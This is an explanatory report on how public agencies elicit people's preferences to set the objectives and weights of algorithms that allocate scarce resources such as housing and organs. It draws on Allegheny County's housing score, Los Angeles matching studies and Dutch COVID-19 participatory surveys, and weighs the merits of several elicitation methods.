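# Eliciting public preferences to set objectives for government resource-allocation algorithms

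## What does setting an objective for a government allocation algorithm involve?

Public agencies do not have enough subsidised homes, donor organs or caseworker hours for everyone who qualifies, and they have long used rules such as queues, lotteries and points tables to decide who comes first. An allocation algorithm is a fixed procedure that decides, or advises on, who gets a scarce public resource. It may be a formula that someone could work out on paper or a computer model that has learned from past records how to score people. Its objective is the ordering its builders designed it to follow or the quantity they designed it to optimise, for instance "house the people in most danger first" or "keep as many people as possible from returning to the street".

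Those two objectives would assign some homes to different people, and data alone cannot show which objective is right. One response is preference elicitation, in which researchers or officials ask people structured questions to learn which outcomes or rules they prefer, then build the answers into the algorithm. They may ask agency staff, doctors, the general public or affected residents, meaning people who may be housed, turned away or investigated because of the algorithm's output.

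### The parts of an allocation algorithm

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, has used a computer-generated score since August 2020 to rank homeless people for places in long-term housing programmes, and it publishes how the score works. In 2019, about 800 units became available as occupants left, according to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Allegheny Housing Assessment (AHA) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* (2026). More than 2,000 households were eligible that year, so the county could serve fewer than half of them.

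The criteria are four things that might happen to a person over the next 12 months without housing: a mental health inpatient stay, a jail booking, four or more emergency room visits, or another spell of homelessness. Statistical models estimate the chance of each from records the county already holds, such as health claims, jail stays and earlier nights in shelters. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Allegheny Housing Assessment* (2026), a report on the latest update, explains how these estimates become a score. Each model rates a person on a scale up to 20. A rating of 20 earns 5 points for jail, hospital or emergency visits and 15 points for homelessness, and lower ratings earn fewer. The sum determines a final score from 1 to 10, where 10 means the highest risk.

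Capacity sets the cut-off, so the cut-off can move when a programme opens or closes, even if no applicant's circumstances have changed. In practice, the people most likely to get a place are single adults with a score of 10 and families with a score of 7 or more.

The last part is the official. A county coordinator makes the final referral, and intake staff can call a case conference when a score does not fit what the person has told them. However, *Algorithm-Assisted Decision Making and Racial Disparities in Housing* (Cheng, Drayton and colleagues, 2024), whose co-authors include the tool's lead developer, found that strict eligibility rules limit how far staff can change anyone's place on the waiting list. Bail judges and child-protection screeners have much more discretion over the scores they see. Housing staff can also give a questionnaire when a person's records are thin, and the higher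 of the two scores counts. White clients were about twice as likely as Black clients to take the questionnaire, and the study names its use as one reason why racial gaps in service persisted after the county adopted the new score.

### Objectives and constraints

*Local Justice and the Algorithmic Allocation of Scarce Societal Resources* (Das, 2021) draws on the political philosopher Jon Elster to describe three principles that institutions have tended to follow when they ration by individual welfare. They can serve whoever is worst off beforehand, as most American homelessness systems try to do. They can serve whoever will be best off afterwards, as some selective public schools do. Or they can serve whoever gains most, as battlefield medics do when they pass over both the lightly wounded and the dying. Even a perfect forecast of every patient's or tenant's future would not determine which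 principle to use. Das gives the example of organ waiting lists, which commonly favour the sickest patients, partly because people do not want to live in a society that might abandon them, even though transplanting healthier patients earlier might produce better results overall.

Official language often conflates the principles. A stated objective is the aim that officials and documents give. In *Improving Prioritization of Housing Services* (2023), the Allegheny County Department of Human Services says it aims to house people "at highest need" who "would benefit from it the most". Those are two objectives, and they conflict when the person in most danger is not the one whom a home would help most. Allegheny's score predicts danger. The 2025 update brought it somewhat closer to predicting benefit, because staff added the risk of future homelessness, reasoning that the housing programmes nearly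 eliminate that risk. An algorithm's implied objective is the aim that would best explain the allocations it actually makes, and it may differ from the stated one.

An objective can also concern the whole system rather than the order of individuals. Much existing work on organ allocation asks people which of two patients should come first. In *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) object that this confuses means with ends. They instead ask what people want a heart-allocation policy to achieve over time in deaths on the waiting list, results after transplant, geographic ease and equity. A computer then finds the ranking rule that achieves those outcomes.

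A constraint is a limit that the algorithm must respect regardless of the scores. Allegheny reserves some beds for veterans, some for families with children and some for people aged 18 to 24. *Toward AI Matching Policies in Homeless Services* (Johnston, Koumoundouros and colleagues, 2025) reports that some supportive units in Los Angeles are open only to veterans or to people with an HIV/AIDS diagnosis because the building's funder required it. Somebody chose each of these rules, even though applicants encounter them as fixed.

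Fairness requirements can also be constraints, and they require the same kind of choice. Johnston and colleagues showed Los Angeles policymakers two versions of a matching algorithm, one that equalised the rate at which racial groups received housing and one that equalised the rate at which they successfully left homelessness. Earlier research had found that a single policy is very unlikely to do both.

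### Weights: two applicants for one home

A weight is the share of influence that one criterion has in a combined score. The usual formula, which British civil servants can find in the Government Analysis Function's *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)* (2024), multiplies the value on each criterion by its weight and adds up the results:

V = (v₁ × w₁) + (v₂ × w₂) + …

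The values usually run from 0 to 100, and the weights sum to 1.

Suppose one home is free and two people want it. Applicant A scores 90 on urgency and 40 on expected benefit, because A is in great danger but the home would help only somewhat. Applicant B scores 60 and 80. With equal weights, A's total is 65 and B's is 70, so B gets the home. If urgency carries 70% of the weight, A's total is 75 and B's is 66, so A gets it. If w is the urgency weight, A's total is 40 + 50w and B's is 80 − 20w. The totals are equal when w is 4/7, or about 57%, and A gets the home when w is higher.

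The applicants are the same in both calculations, and who gets the home depends on whether urgency has a weight of 55% or 60%. Better evidence might correct the 90 or the 80, but it could not settle which weight is right. The British guide makes the same distinction by having subject experts supply the evidence on how each option performs and a separate group, the "decision stakeholders", supply the preferences.

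A weight also has meaning only in relation to the scale it multiplies. If the housing office rescores both criteria so that the worse applicant gets 0 and the better gets 100, A has 100 for urgency and 0 for benefit, B has the reverse, and the ranking changes at an urgency weight of 50%. An urgency weight of 55% then gives the home to A, whereas on the old scales it gave the home to B. For this reason, the guide rejects the common practice of asking people how important a criterion sounds. People may give safety a very large weight, for example, even when the options barely differ on it. Analysts should instead ask how much the difference between the worst and best levels matters, which is one of several methods for deriving weights.

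Allegheny's update changed the weights in a working system. In 2025, Allegheny County Department of Human Services staff added future homelessness to the outcomes in the score and gave it half the weight, leaving a sixth for each of the other three outcomes. In their comparison of the old and new models, men's share of single people with a score of 10 rose from 68% to 77%, while women's share fell from 30% to 23%. Staff attributed the rise in men's share to the new component, since 38% of men and 26% of women in the data became homeless again within a year. They concluded that the update does not substantially shift the allocation of resources, but this understates the change for women on the singles list.

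Some agencies rank whole categories of applicants and serve each in turn until the money runs out, or give each category a fixed share, instead of adding criteria together. *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms* (Moon and Guha, 2026) compared the two designs using shelter counts from a large North American city, assuming there were homes for only 5% of the shelter population. When families came strictly before single adults, refugee claimants had a 26% higher chance of a home than other people because they were more likely to live in families. When families got 70% of the homes and single adults 30%, the gap shrank to 13%. Lotteries and first-come-first-served queues avoid ranking people by need, but officials may find that indefensible when some applicants are in far greater need than others.

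### Proxies, false alarms and missed cases

County databases do not measure suffering directly, so Allegheny's model predicts four outcomes as proxies, which are measurable quantities that stand in for the one that matters. The county calls these outcomes "indicators of harm", and its analysts checked them against deaths. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services reports that people in the top tenth of predicted risk were about twice as likely as everyone else to die within 12 months of contacting the county. This is fair evidence that the score tracks serious harm, but it does not settle whether a jail booking should count as much as a psychiatric admission, or what to do about harms missing from the records. For example, the model does not predict domestic violence, and the county handles it through a separate question and dedicated beds. Proxies can also fail badly, as when a health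 system uses spending as a proxy for need.

Any prediction will be wrong about some people. A false alarm, or false positive, is a flag that turns out to be wrong. A missed case, or false negative, is a real case that the algorithm did not flag. Of the tenth of people with Allegheny's highest scores, 39% had a jail booking within the year, so the other 61% were false alarms for jail. Some of that 61% will have gone to hospital or returned to a shelter instead, so the score is a better general warning than these figures suggest. The same tenth included 22% of all the people who had a booking, so the other 78% were missed cases. A lower cut-off would catch more real cases but raise more false alarms, and a county with a fixed number of homes cannot simply lower it.

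The harm an error does depends on how the algorithm is used. In housing, a false alarm may give a home to someone who would have managed without it while another person stays on the street. In a check for benefit fraud, a false alarm puts an honest claimant under investigation. People's tolerance for alarm, meaning how many false alarms they will accept in order to catch real cases, is also a value judgement.

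What counts as a false positive depends on what the model treats as a "positive". *Fairness Theatre* (McConvey, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) studies a system that predicts which college students will succeed. A false positive in that system is a struggling student who the model predicts will do well and whom no adviser contacts. In this report, that student is a missed case.

### Whose preferences, and how to learn them

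An analyst can learn people's priorities by asking them questions, which gives stated preferences, or by inferring the priorities from past decisions, which gives revealed preferences. *Robust Active Preference Elicitation* (Vayanos, Ye and colleagues, 2020) uses stated preferences for housing policy, collected through pairwise comparisons, which ask people which of two options is better. Surveys of this kind typically stop at around ten questions to avoid tiring people. Using past decisions requires no survey, but those decisions reflect the habits and shortages of their time. Officials at the Los Angeles Homeless Services Authority agreed, in talks with the researchers, that the existing way of matching people to homes did not align with particular policy objectives, so past matches would be a poor guide to what those officials want.

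In most systems, several groups set the objective, though some of them would not describe their work that way. Legislators and funders set the broad terms. The US housing department, for instance, requires local homelessness systems that take its money to assess applicants and put the most vulnerable first. Agencies then decide what "vulnerable" means. In Allegheny, an internal team chose the 2025 changes. In Los Angeles, the 13 policymakers whom Johnston and colleagues interviewed, some of whom had been homeless, directly influence the matching rules.

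When an agency buys its algorithm, the vendor does much of this. McConvey and colleagues describe colleges whose vendors choose the data, define the outcome and decide what to optimise, so the college can adjust only the output scores. The team tested six such adjustments on records from one Ontario college, under simulated contract limits. The adjustments moved errors from one group of students to another without consistently reducing the disparities. Agencies may also have difficulty getting help from the vendor. *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* (2024) describes a city that was struggling to reach its vendor and discovered that its contract allowed five support calls.

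Data scientists make the remaining choices, often under pressure from the data they have. For *Measurement as Bricolage* (2025), Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues interviewed 15 of them in healthcare and education about how they turn a vague goal such as "healthcare need" into something a model can predict. They considered a measure's validity, simplicity and cost, whether it would carry over to other settings, and whether the model could predict it at all. If it could not, they might swap in another outcome. No one in this process has to write the objective down. *Challenging the Human-in-the-loop in Algorithmic Decision-making* (2024) attributes the lack of a written objective partly to the difficulty of putting values into words. It proposes interviewing the decision-makers, drafting an objective from their answers, and revising it with them until it reflects what they care about. Technical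 debates about fairness tend to take as given the social objective, the people subject to the decision and the decisions available, though *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (2018) treats each of these as a choice that affects whether the model does any good.

This dispersal of control is a reason to ask residents about the objective. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) treats agencies and their suppliers as agents of the public, who set the criteria and manage the errors on its behalf while the public usually sees only the results. Asking people beforehand gives them some say over the criteria. It may also make them more willing to accept the outcome, which Das sees as a benefit of letting stakeholders build the objective.

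Vayanos and colleagues put their questions to policymakers rather than residents. They see it as a policymaker's job to balance the interests of the people served, in line with the policymaker's own values. But any group can write its prejudices into a rule. Das cites a committee in 1960s Seattle that relied heavily on social worth and economic status when choosing which patients would receive scarce dialysis treatment.

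Consultation can also change parts of an algorithm other than its objective. Allegheny County held five focus groups with homeless clients in early 2020, about two years after work on the model began and about six months before launch. Clients and others worried that the county's records were incomplete or wrong. The county's Department of Human Services credits community feedback for data checks and the back-up questionnaire, but not for the choice of outcomes or their weights.

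## How are people's value judgements turned into weights?

Few people could say whether urgency should make up 55% or 60% of a housing score, yet in the earlier example that difference determined which of two applicants got the home. Vayanos and colleagues similarly observe that policymakers can usually choose between two policies but find it very hard to spell out everything they want from one. Analysts therefore ask people easier questions and calculate the weights from the answers. In the four methods described here, people compare criteria, individual cases, whole policies or packages of measures.

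### Comparing criteria: the analytic hierarchy process

Thomas Saaty developed the analytic hierarchy process at the University of Pennsylvania in the early 1970s. People compare criteria two at a time, judging which matters more and how many times more. On the scale R. W. Saaty describes in *The Analytic Hierarchy Process* (1987), 1 means that two criteria are equally important, 3 that one is moderately more important, 5 strongly, 7 very strongly and 9 extremely, with even numbers for answers in between. The US transplant network used this method in the public exercise on lung allocation that Alcorn announced in *Update on the Continuous Distribution of Organs Project* (2020).

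Suppose someone compares three criteria for allocating an organ: medical urgency, survival after the transplant, and distance from the donor hospital. She judges that urgency counts 3 times as much as survival and 5 times as much as distance, and that survival counts 2 times as much as distance. The analyst enters her answers in a grid, where each number shows how many times more the row counts than the column:

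| | Urgency | Survival | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urgency | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Survival | 1/3 | 1 | 2 |
| Distance | 1/5 | 1/2 | 1 |

She has to answer only the questions above the diagonal, because those answers determine the ones below it. If urgency counts 3 times as much as survival, survival must count a third as much as urgency. With n criteria, a person answers n(n − 1)/2 questions, which is 3 for three criteria and 45 for ten.

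If her answers fitted together perfectly, every number in the grid would be the ratio of two weights. Real answers rarely do, so the analyst needs weights that take account of the whole grid. Saaty uses the grid's principal eigenvector, which is the list of weights w that satisfies

A × w = λ × w

where A is the grid and λ is the largest number for which a solution exists. In other words, multiplying the grid by the weights changes their size but not their proportions. A computer can find them by multiplying the grid by itself many times, adding up each row and rescaling the totals so that they sum to 1.

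With only three criteria, the analyst can get the same result more quickly by multiplying the numbers in each row and taking the cube root. The row products here are 15, 2/3 and 1/10, and their cube roots are 2.466, 0.874 and 0.464. Dividing each cube root by their total of 3.804 gives weights of about 0.65 for urgency, 0.23 for survival and 0.12 for distance.

Her answers are slightly inconsistent. If urgency counts 3 times as much as survival, and survival 2 times as much as distance, urgency should count 6 times as much as distance, but she said 5. λ equals the number of criteria, n, when the answers are perfectly consistent and is larger otherwise. Here it is 3.0037, so the consistency index, (λ − n)/(n − 1), is about 0.0018. The analyst divides this by 0.58, the average index for three-criterion grids filled in at random, to get a consistency ratio of about 0.003.

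Saaty advises people to reconsider their answers when the ratio is much above 0.1. If the same person had called urgency and distance equally important, her ratio would have been 0.32. The limit of 0.1 is a rule of thumb. Saaty argues that consistency should matter about ten times as much as inconsistency, but that people need some room for inconsistency to be able to revise their views. Someone can have a low ratio and still have misunderstood the question, because the ratio only measures how well her answers agree with each other.

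People are usually asked only how much more important one criterion is than another, a practice the British government's guide rejects. Stating each criterion's best and worst levels in the question would help, but it would make the questions longer.

Another difficulty is that when people also use pairwise comparisons to score the options, adding an option can reverse the ranking of the existing ones. Saaty gives an investment example with two equally weighted criteria, return and low risk. Tax-free bonds score 0.54 and securities 0.46. When savings accounts are added, securities score 0.36, savings accounts 0.34 and bonds 0.30, so securities now rank above bonds, even though nobody has changed their judgement of either. This happens because the scores under each criterion must sum to 1, and savings accounts take a different share of the total under each.

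Saaty defends such reversals on the grounds that they probably happen in real decisions. But it would be hard to explain to a patient on a waiting list that she had fallen behind her neighbour because a third person had joined. Saaty's alternative is to rate each option against a fixed standard, as schools do with applicants, so that a new arrival can't change the order of the others. An agency with a changing list can use the comparisons to set its weights, then score applicants on fixed scales.

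### Comparing cases: discrete choice experiments

In a discrete choice experiment, people choose between described cases, and the analyst infers the weights from the pattern of choices, so nobody has to put a number on importance. *Priority setting in the German healthcare system*, for example, describes an experiment in which people chose between hypothetical health interventions that differed on six criteria.

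Researchers first decide which attributes describe a case and which levels each attribute can take, then vary the levels. Mouter, Hernandez and Itten (2021) explain why in *Public participation in crisis policymaking*, using a cup of coffee as an example. If 1,000 people all say they would pay 50 cents for it, researchers still don't know whether they would pay 80. Researchers learn more by splitting people into groups and quoting each group a different price.

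The analyst assumes that each case has a value to the respondent, which is a weighted sum of its attributes:

V = β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …

Each x is the level of an attribute, and each β is a coefficient that the analyst wants to estimate. People do not always choose the case with the higher V, because they also respond to things that the researcher did not measure, and they make mistakes. The logit model treats these influences as random and gives the probability of choosing case A over case B as

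P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^−(V_A − V_B))

The probability that a respondent chooses A is 50% when the two values are equal, and it approaches 100% as A's value rises further above the other. A computer then searches for the coefficients that make the respondents' actual choices most likely.

Suppose a housing survey yields a coefficient of 0.30 for each percentage point of an applicant's risk of dying within a year and 0.05 for each month of waiting. Applicant A has a 4% risk and has waited 6 months, so V is 1.5. Applicant B has a 2% risk and has waited 12 months, so V is 1.2. The model predicts that about 57% of respondents would choose A. If B had waited 18 months, the two would tie.

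The trade-off rate is the ratio of the coefficients, here 0.30 divided by 0.05, so respondents treat one percentage point of risk as equal to six months of waiting. Analysts report the ratio because a single coefficient is hard to interpret. If respondents answered more erratically, all the coefficients would shrink together, but their ratios would stay about the same.

To use these results in a scoring formula, the analyst multiplies each coefficient by the range of its attribute and rescales the products to sum to 1. If risk runs from 0 to 10% and waiting from 0 to 60 months, both products are 3 and each attribute gets half the weight. If the longest wait is instead 120 months, waiting gets two-thirds of the weight, even though respondents' preferences are the same.

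Ten or so choices are usually too few to estimate one person's coefficients precisely, so analysts pool many people's answers, and the average may describe hardly anyone. *What Value Do Dutch Citizens Place on Health Interventions* reports an experiment in which 614 people traded total health gains against insurance premiums and the distribution of the gains between income groups. The researchers found four groups of roughly equal size. One put most weight on total health and prevention, another on equal distribution, a third was open to giving poorer people more, and the fourth cared most about cost. Estimating these weights does not settle whose should go into a policy.

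Researchers also have to decide whether to name the policies they describe. In an unlabelled experiment, respondents see only attributes, such as lives saved and cost, so the analyst can apply the coefficients to policies that nobody has proposed yet. In a labelled experiment, respondents also see what the policy is, and can object to it for reasons the attributes do not cover.

When the attributes are results that a policy would produce, mixing their levels freely can create combinations that no policy could achieve, as Johnston, Blessenohl and colleagues (2023) point out in *Deploying a Robust Active Preference Elicitation Algorithm on MTurk*. A respondent might choose a housing system with very few returns to homelessness and perfectly equal results for every group, and the agency would learn little about which achievable system she would accept.

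### Comparing whole policies: robust active preference elicitation

Vayanos and colleagues avoid that problem by starting with a list of policies that an agency could run. With their method, robust active preference elicitation, the analyst tries to find a good policy for one decision-maker in about ten questions, and can often do so without learning that person's exact weights.

Each policy has a score on each attribute, and the person's utility for the policy is the weighted sum of those scores. At first, the analyst may know only that the weights are not negative and sum to 1. Each answer the person gives rules out some of the remaining possible weights.

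Suppose an agency is choosing between three policies, which it has scored out of 100 for keeping people housed and for fairness between groups. Policy P scores 90 and 40, Q scores 60 and 80, and R scores 70 and 62. If w is the weight on keeping people housed and 1 − w is the weight on fairness, the utilities are 40 + 50w for P, 80 − 20w for Q and 62 + 8w for R. Before people are asked any questions, w could be anything from 0 to 1. The lowest possible utility is 40 for P, 60 for Q and 62 for R, so R is the safest recommendation.

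Now suppose there is time for one question. If the person prefers P to Q, w must be at least 4/7, and P then has a utility of at least 68.6. If she prefers Q, w is at most 4/7, and it is Q that has a utility of at least 68.6. A computer can work out the same guarantee for every possible question:

| Question | Guaranteed utility after each answer | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|
| P or Q? | 68.6 if P, 68.6 if Q | 68.6 |
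| P or R? | 66.2 if P, 69.5 if R | 66.2 |
| Q or R? | 67.1 if Q, 72.1 if R | 67.1 |

The best question, here P or Q, is the one with the highest guarantee after its least helpful answer. In a longer survey, the computer repeats the calculation after every answer and treats each question as if it were the last. This shortcut avoids planning the whole sequence in advance, which would take far too much computing. Several earlier methods chose questions to narrow the range of weights as fast as possible, whereas Vayanos and colleagues narrow it only where that would improve the recommendation.

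People sometimes give answers that contradict their own weights, especially when two policies are almost equally good. The analyst therefore keeps a set of weights that conflicts slightly with some answers, as long as the conflicts across all the questions add up to no more than a fixed limit. A higher limit protects better against mistaken answers but makes each answer less informative.

An analyst can also judge policies by regret, which is how far a policy's utility falls short of the best policy's under the same weights. Minimising the largest possible regret usually leads to less cautious recommendations than maximising the lowest possible utility, and it changes which questions are worth asking.

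Vayanos and colleagues prove that, under this cautious approach, asking questions does not improve the guaranteed utility if an agency can blend its policies freely. In the example, an agency that used P for two-sevenths of its homes and Q for the rest would have a guarantee of 68.6 without asking any questions, assuming that the scores average out. Questions could still lead to a better policy for a particular person, but the worst-case measure does not count that improvement. The method is most useful when an agency must choose one policy from a list.

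The team applied the method to housing in Los Angeles, where Johnston and colleagues report more than 75,000 homeless people in January 2024 and 22,266 permanent housing units, most of them occupied. At the time of the study, staff gave people a questionnaire and a vulnerability score from 0 to 17. Those who scored 12 or more were supposed to get supportive housing, but there were too few units to follow this rule. An official committee had found that Black people returned to homelessness at twice the rate of White people, although both groups received housing at equal rates.

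For their numerical study, Vayanos and colleagues used records of 22,165 single adults from 16 local homelessness systems, rather than a Los Angeles dataset. They generated 25 candidate policies, each a short decision tree that sorted people by their characteristics and gave each group a certain chance of supportive housing, short-term rental help or services alone. They described each policy by 17 attributes. One was the share of people who would still have a home after a year, two measured how simple the tree was, and the other 14 concerned fairness by race, gender and age.

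To estimate what each policy would have achieved, the researchers had to assume that the recorded characteristics explained who had received which kind of help. They then simulated the answers of 50 policymakers with randomly chosen weights. Seven questions were enough to find each one's best policy out of 25 when the answers were consistent, and the recommended policy ranked sixth or better when the answers contained errors. In a separate test with all the questions fixed in advance, one well-chosen question limited the possible regret more than ten random questions did on average.

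These are good results, but the simulated policymakers had exactly the additive preferences that the method assumes. The study therefore shows that the computer chooses questions well if that assumption holds, but not what Los Angeles officials want. The team planned to ask them but had not yet done so when it wrote up the work.

Johnston, Blessenohl and colleagues later tried the method on real people, using policies for allocating critical care beds to COVID-19 patients. They analysed answers from 193 online workers, about half of whom worked in healthcare. Each person answered ten questions selected by the method and ten random ones, and then chose between the policies that the two sets of answers produced. Of the 155 people who had a preference, 94 chose the policy from the selected questions and 61 chose the policy from the random ones. Asking people individually was also worthwhile,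 since 128 of the 193 gave a sequence of answers that nobody else gave.

### Choosing a package: participatory value evaluation

Participatory value evaluation puts members of the public in a policymaker's position. They see the options the government is considering, the estimated effects of each, and a limit on the resources available. They can recommend any combination of options that fits within the limit, or none, and they explain their choices in writing.

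Mouter and colleagues used it in the Netherlands in spring 2020, when the government was deciding how to relax its first COVID-19 lockdown. They began designing the survey with officials on 9 April and delivered the final results on 6 May. Participants chose from eight measures, such as allowing visitors in nursing homes, reopening restaurants and bars, and lifting all restrictions in the northern provinces. The scarce resource was hospital capacity rather than money, and no package of measures could add more than 50% to the pressure on the healthcare system. The survey included a warning that the system would be overstretched above 25% and seriously overstretched above 40%.

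For each measure, participants saw estimates of the extra pressure, deaths among people under and over 70, lasting injuries, and households that would avoid a long-term loss of income. The researchers prepared 60 versions with different figures. Reopening "contact professions", whose work involves close contact with clients, might cause 200 extra deaths among people over 70 in one version and 1,000 in another.

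The survey was open to anyone, and 26,293 people took part. Because campaigners could have mobilised supporters to fill it in, the team also recruited 3,358 people from a panel that matched the adult population by age and gender. The panel members were more cautious, choosing packages that added 28% to the pressure on healthcare on average, compared with 32% in the open survey.

To analyse the choices, the team assumed that people pick the package with the highest total utility. That total is the sum of the utilities of the chosen measures, plus the value of any hospital capacity left unused. Leaving out the random part, the utility of one measure is

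exp(δ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …)

where each x is an effect, such as extra deaths, and each β is its coefficient. The constant δ covers everything else about the measure that attracts people or puts them off.

With average estimates of the effects, the best package was to reopen contact professions, reopen other businesses apart from hospitality, and let close family members from different households meet. This would increase pressure on healthcare by 32%, well below the limit. With pessimistic estimates, the best package was to reopen only contact professions. On 6 May the government decided to begin with contact professions, though the researchers do not know whether their results had any influence.

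Trade-off rates come from ratios of coefficients, as in a discrete choice experiment. The coefficient for deaths was −0.8486 among people under 70 and −0.5084 among people over 70. From these figures, Mouter and colleagues conclude that participants valued preventing 100 deaths in the younger group as much as preventing 168 in the older one. If the errors in the two coefficients are independent, the published margins of error are compatible with any ratio from about 1 to 2.5. The coefficients in the team's second model, which accounts for participants' age, gender and education, imply 148 older deaths instead of 168.

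The constants raise a larger doubt about using such coefficients elsewhere. According to the published estimates, an increase from 200 to 1,000 deaths among people over 70 would make a measure only about 4% less attractive. The constants alone make reopening contact professions almost five times as attractive as lifting restrictions for people with immunity. Participants seem to have responded much more to the measure itself than to the number of deaths listed with it.

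Their written comments help explain this. Many objected to treating regions or groups differently because they thought it would divide the country. In a sample of 600 participants, 113 gave this kind of reason for opposing the northern option, and 122 thought the measure would be impossible to enforce. If an agency put only the coefficients for deaths and incomes into an algorithm, it would leave out those objections.

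### Burden, additive weights and realistic trade-offs

| Method | What people compare | Number of questions | What the analyst obtains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analytic hierarchy process | Pairs of criteria | 3 for three criteria, 45 for ten | One person's weights |
| Discrete choice experiment | Described cases | Usually around 10 | Average weights for a group |
| Robust active elicitation | Pairs of whole policies | Around 10 | A recommended policy for one person |
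| Participatory value evaluation | Packages within a limit | One large task | A ranking of packages, and weights on their effects |

The number of questions is a poor guide to the effort involved. Each comparison in the analytic hierarchy process is short, but a model can require many of them. Saaty describes a model for the Finnish parliament's decision about what kind of power plant to build. It has three main criteria, nine subcriteria and three options, so a member would make 39 comparisons to complete it. In the experiment on critical care beds, people took 6.5 minutes on average to answer 21 questions, each comparing two policies on 14 figures. That is less than 20 seconds per question, so many people probably looked at only a few of the figures. In the Dutch survey, some participants found the task too complex, and highly educated people were overrepresented, although correcting for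 this did not change the best package.

All four methods usually involve adding things up. Thomas Saaty (1999), in *The Seven Pillars of the Analytic Hierarchy Process*, lists additive combination as one of that method's foundations. Adding lets strength on one criterion make up for weakness on any other, but many people do not think that way. For instance, someone may believe that urgency should count only if the home would help the applicant.

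Analysts can partly allow for this. In a discrete choice experiment, they can add a coefficient for the combination of two attributes, but they need more answers to estimate it. Vayanos and colleagues kept their weighted sum and added attributes to it, including the result for the worst-off racial group, so that a high average could not completely hide a bad outcome for one group.

Packages of measures raise the same issue, because the value of one measure can depend on the others. *Participatory Budgeting* (2020), a survey of research on letting residents allocate public money, notes that most of the positive theoretical results depend on simplified preferences, whereas residents' real preferences involve complex synergies between projects. Some of the Dutch participants wanted to reopen contact professions first and relax other rules only if that went well, a preference about order that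 a sum of separate utilities cannot represent.

The methods differ most in how far they make people face a realistic trade-off. *Public health economics and upstream income-based policies* warns that people may support a policy but be unwilling to give up anything for it. Participants can compare criteria in the abstract without giving anything up. A discrete choice experiment makes them give something up, though possibly in a choice that no government could offer. Robust active elicitation and participatory value evaluation come closer to the real decision, provided that the estimated effects are right. However, a participatory value evaluation does not always force a hard choice. In another Dutch one, which *Value Preferences Estimation and Disambiguation in Hybrid Participatory Systems* (2024) analyses, 1,376 people divided 100 points among six options for local energy policy.

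*How to build a campfire?* (2026) compares both kinds of task in one survey about home heating. Participants first divided 45 points among nine statements to show what mattered to them, with no constraints. They then chose a heating policy by moving sliders that showed the consequences. Those who gave the most points to low costs generally chose individual heating systems, even though these cost more. They may have cared more about making their own choices than their points suggested, or they may have overlooked the higher cost. Either way, an agency that built its objective from the points alone would have favoured cheaper systems than the ones these people chose.

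## Whose answers should count, and how are they combined?

Robust active elicitation recommends a policy based on one person's answers. An agency that used it with 500 residents might get many different recommendations for a single waiting list. The agency has to decide whose answers to collect and how to combine them, and either decision can change who gets a home.

### Who might be asked

The argument for asking the general public is that officials act on their behalf, so the decision belongs to them. Most people also have no application pending, so they have little reason to favour a criterion just because it would move them up the waiting list. But many of them know little about homelessness or organ failure.

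People who may receive the resource know more about their own needs, and they live with the results. Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) argue in *WeBuildAI* that people are sometimes the best experts on what they need. But current applicants stand to gain from criteria that suit them, and surveying only applicants leaves out people who won't need help until next year.

A rule can also harm people, for instance by refusing them, putting them under investigation or upsetting an arrangement they rely on. These people have a strong claim to be asked because they suffer from the agency's mistakes. Lee and colleagues describe software for scheduling school start times in Boston. Its designers wanted to reduce racial disparities but overlooked other things that mattered to the people affected. The community opposed it, and the city never adopted it. Some people may not want an algorithm at all, and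 they can't say so if they are only asked about weights.

Frontline staff know things about their clients that the database leaves out. One of the 13 Los Angeles policymakers whom Johnston and colleagues interviewed pointed out that a client's record may list a disability without showing whether it is a missing leg or schizophrenia, while a caseworker may know. But caseworkers also want to get their own clients housed, and some policymakers suspected that this inflates the answers on vulnerability questionnaires.

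Officials have to make the whole system work within its budget and the law. Johnston and colleagues interviewed 13 policymakers because policymakers are used to thinking about the system as a whole. Ten advised the Los Angeles Homeless Services Authority, and three represented leading service providers.

The policymakers did not agree on an objective. One was more comfortable equalising the rate at which racial groups receive housing, because past decisions might have underserved Latino and Asian people and an algorithm that learned from the outcomes could repeat this. Another objected that not everyone needs permanent supportive housing. Either version of the algorithm would have helped about 300 more people leave homelessness than the existing system, so they were disagreeing about fairness rather than overall success. They also disagreed about whether to tell clients their place in the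 queue. Two said politicians can influence individual cases, and one of them said staff had to comply when a politician called, whatever the client's score.

These arguments support asking different people different questions. Staff can say what is missing from the records, while the public and affected residents can say how much weight danger should have relative to benefit. Officials can check that a rule is workable and should be accountable for it. The agency still has a problem when the public and affected residents want different things.

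### Protecting unpopular minorities

A majority might want to give former prisoners, drug users or refugees the lowest priority. Consulting more people would then make the allocation rule more popular without making it fairer to those groups.

One reply is to fix people's rights as constraints first and consult the public only on what remains. An agency could rule out race and religion as criteria, guarantee everyone an assessment and an appeal, and then ask the public how much weight to give urgency relative to waiting time. Lee and colleagues suggest a similar limit, which they call "public reason," under which participants could shape the algorithm only in ways justified by principles that everyone shares. They leave open who should set this limit.

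Constraints can exclude people as well as protect them. Several of the Los Angeles policymakers mentioned that undocumented people cannot receive permanent supportive housing. If an agency treated that rule as fixed, it would never consult people on whether the rule was right. Even when a constraint protects a minority's basic rights, the majority can still outvote that minority on every weight, so the method of combining answers matters too.

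### What people want for themselves and for everyone

Someone may want a home for herself and also believe that a family in greater danger should get the next one. Her answer depends on whether she thinks the agency is asking what she wants or who should come first. In *Participatory Algorithmic Management* (Lee, Nigam and colleagues, 2021), 25 shift workers had highly individual preferences about their own hours, but they agreed more about how a manager should schedule everyone fairly. The study was small and concerned a workplace, but it suggests that some apparent disagreement about a rule may come from asking people what they want for themselves.

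Adding up individual preferences can also produce an unjust result. In *What If I Don't Like Any Of The Choices?*, Robertson and Salehi (2020) use the example of assigning students to schools to argue that satisfying as many preferences as possible may hold back social and distributive justice. They would treat preferences as a useful signal within a broader form of democratic participation.

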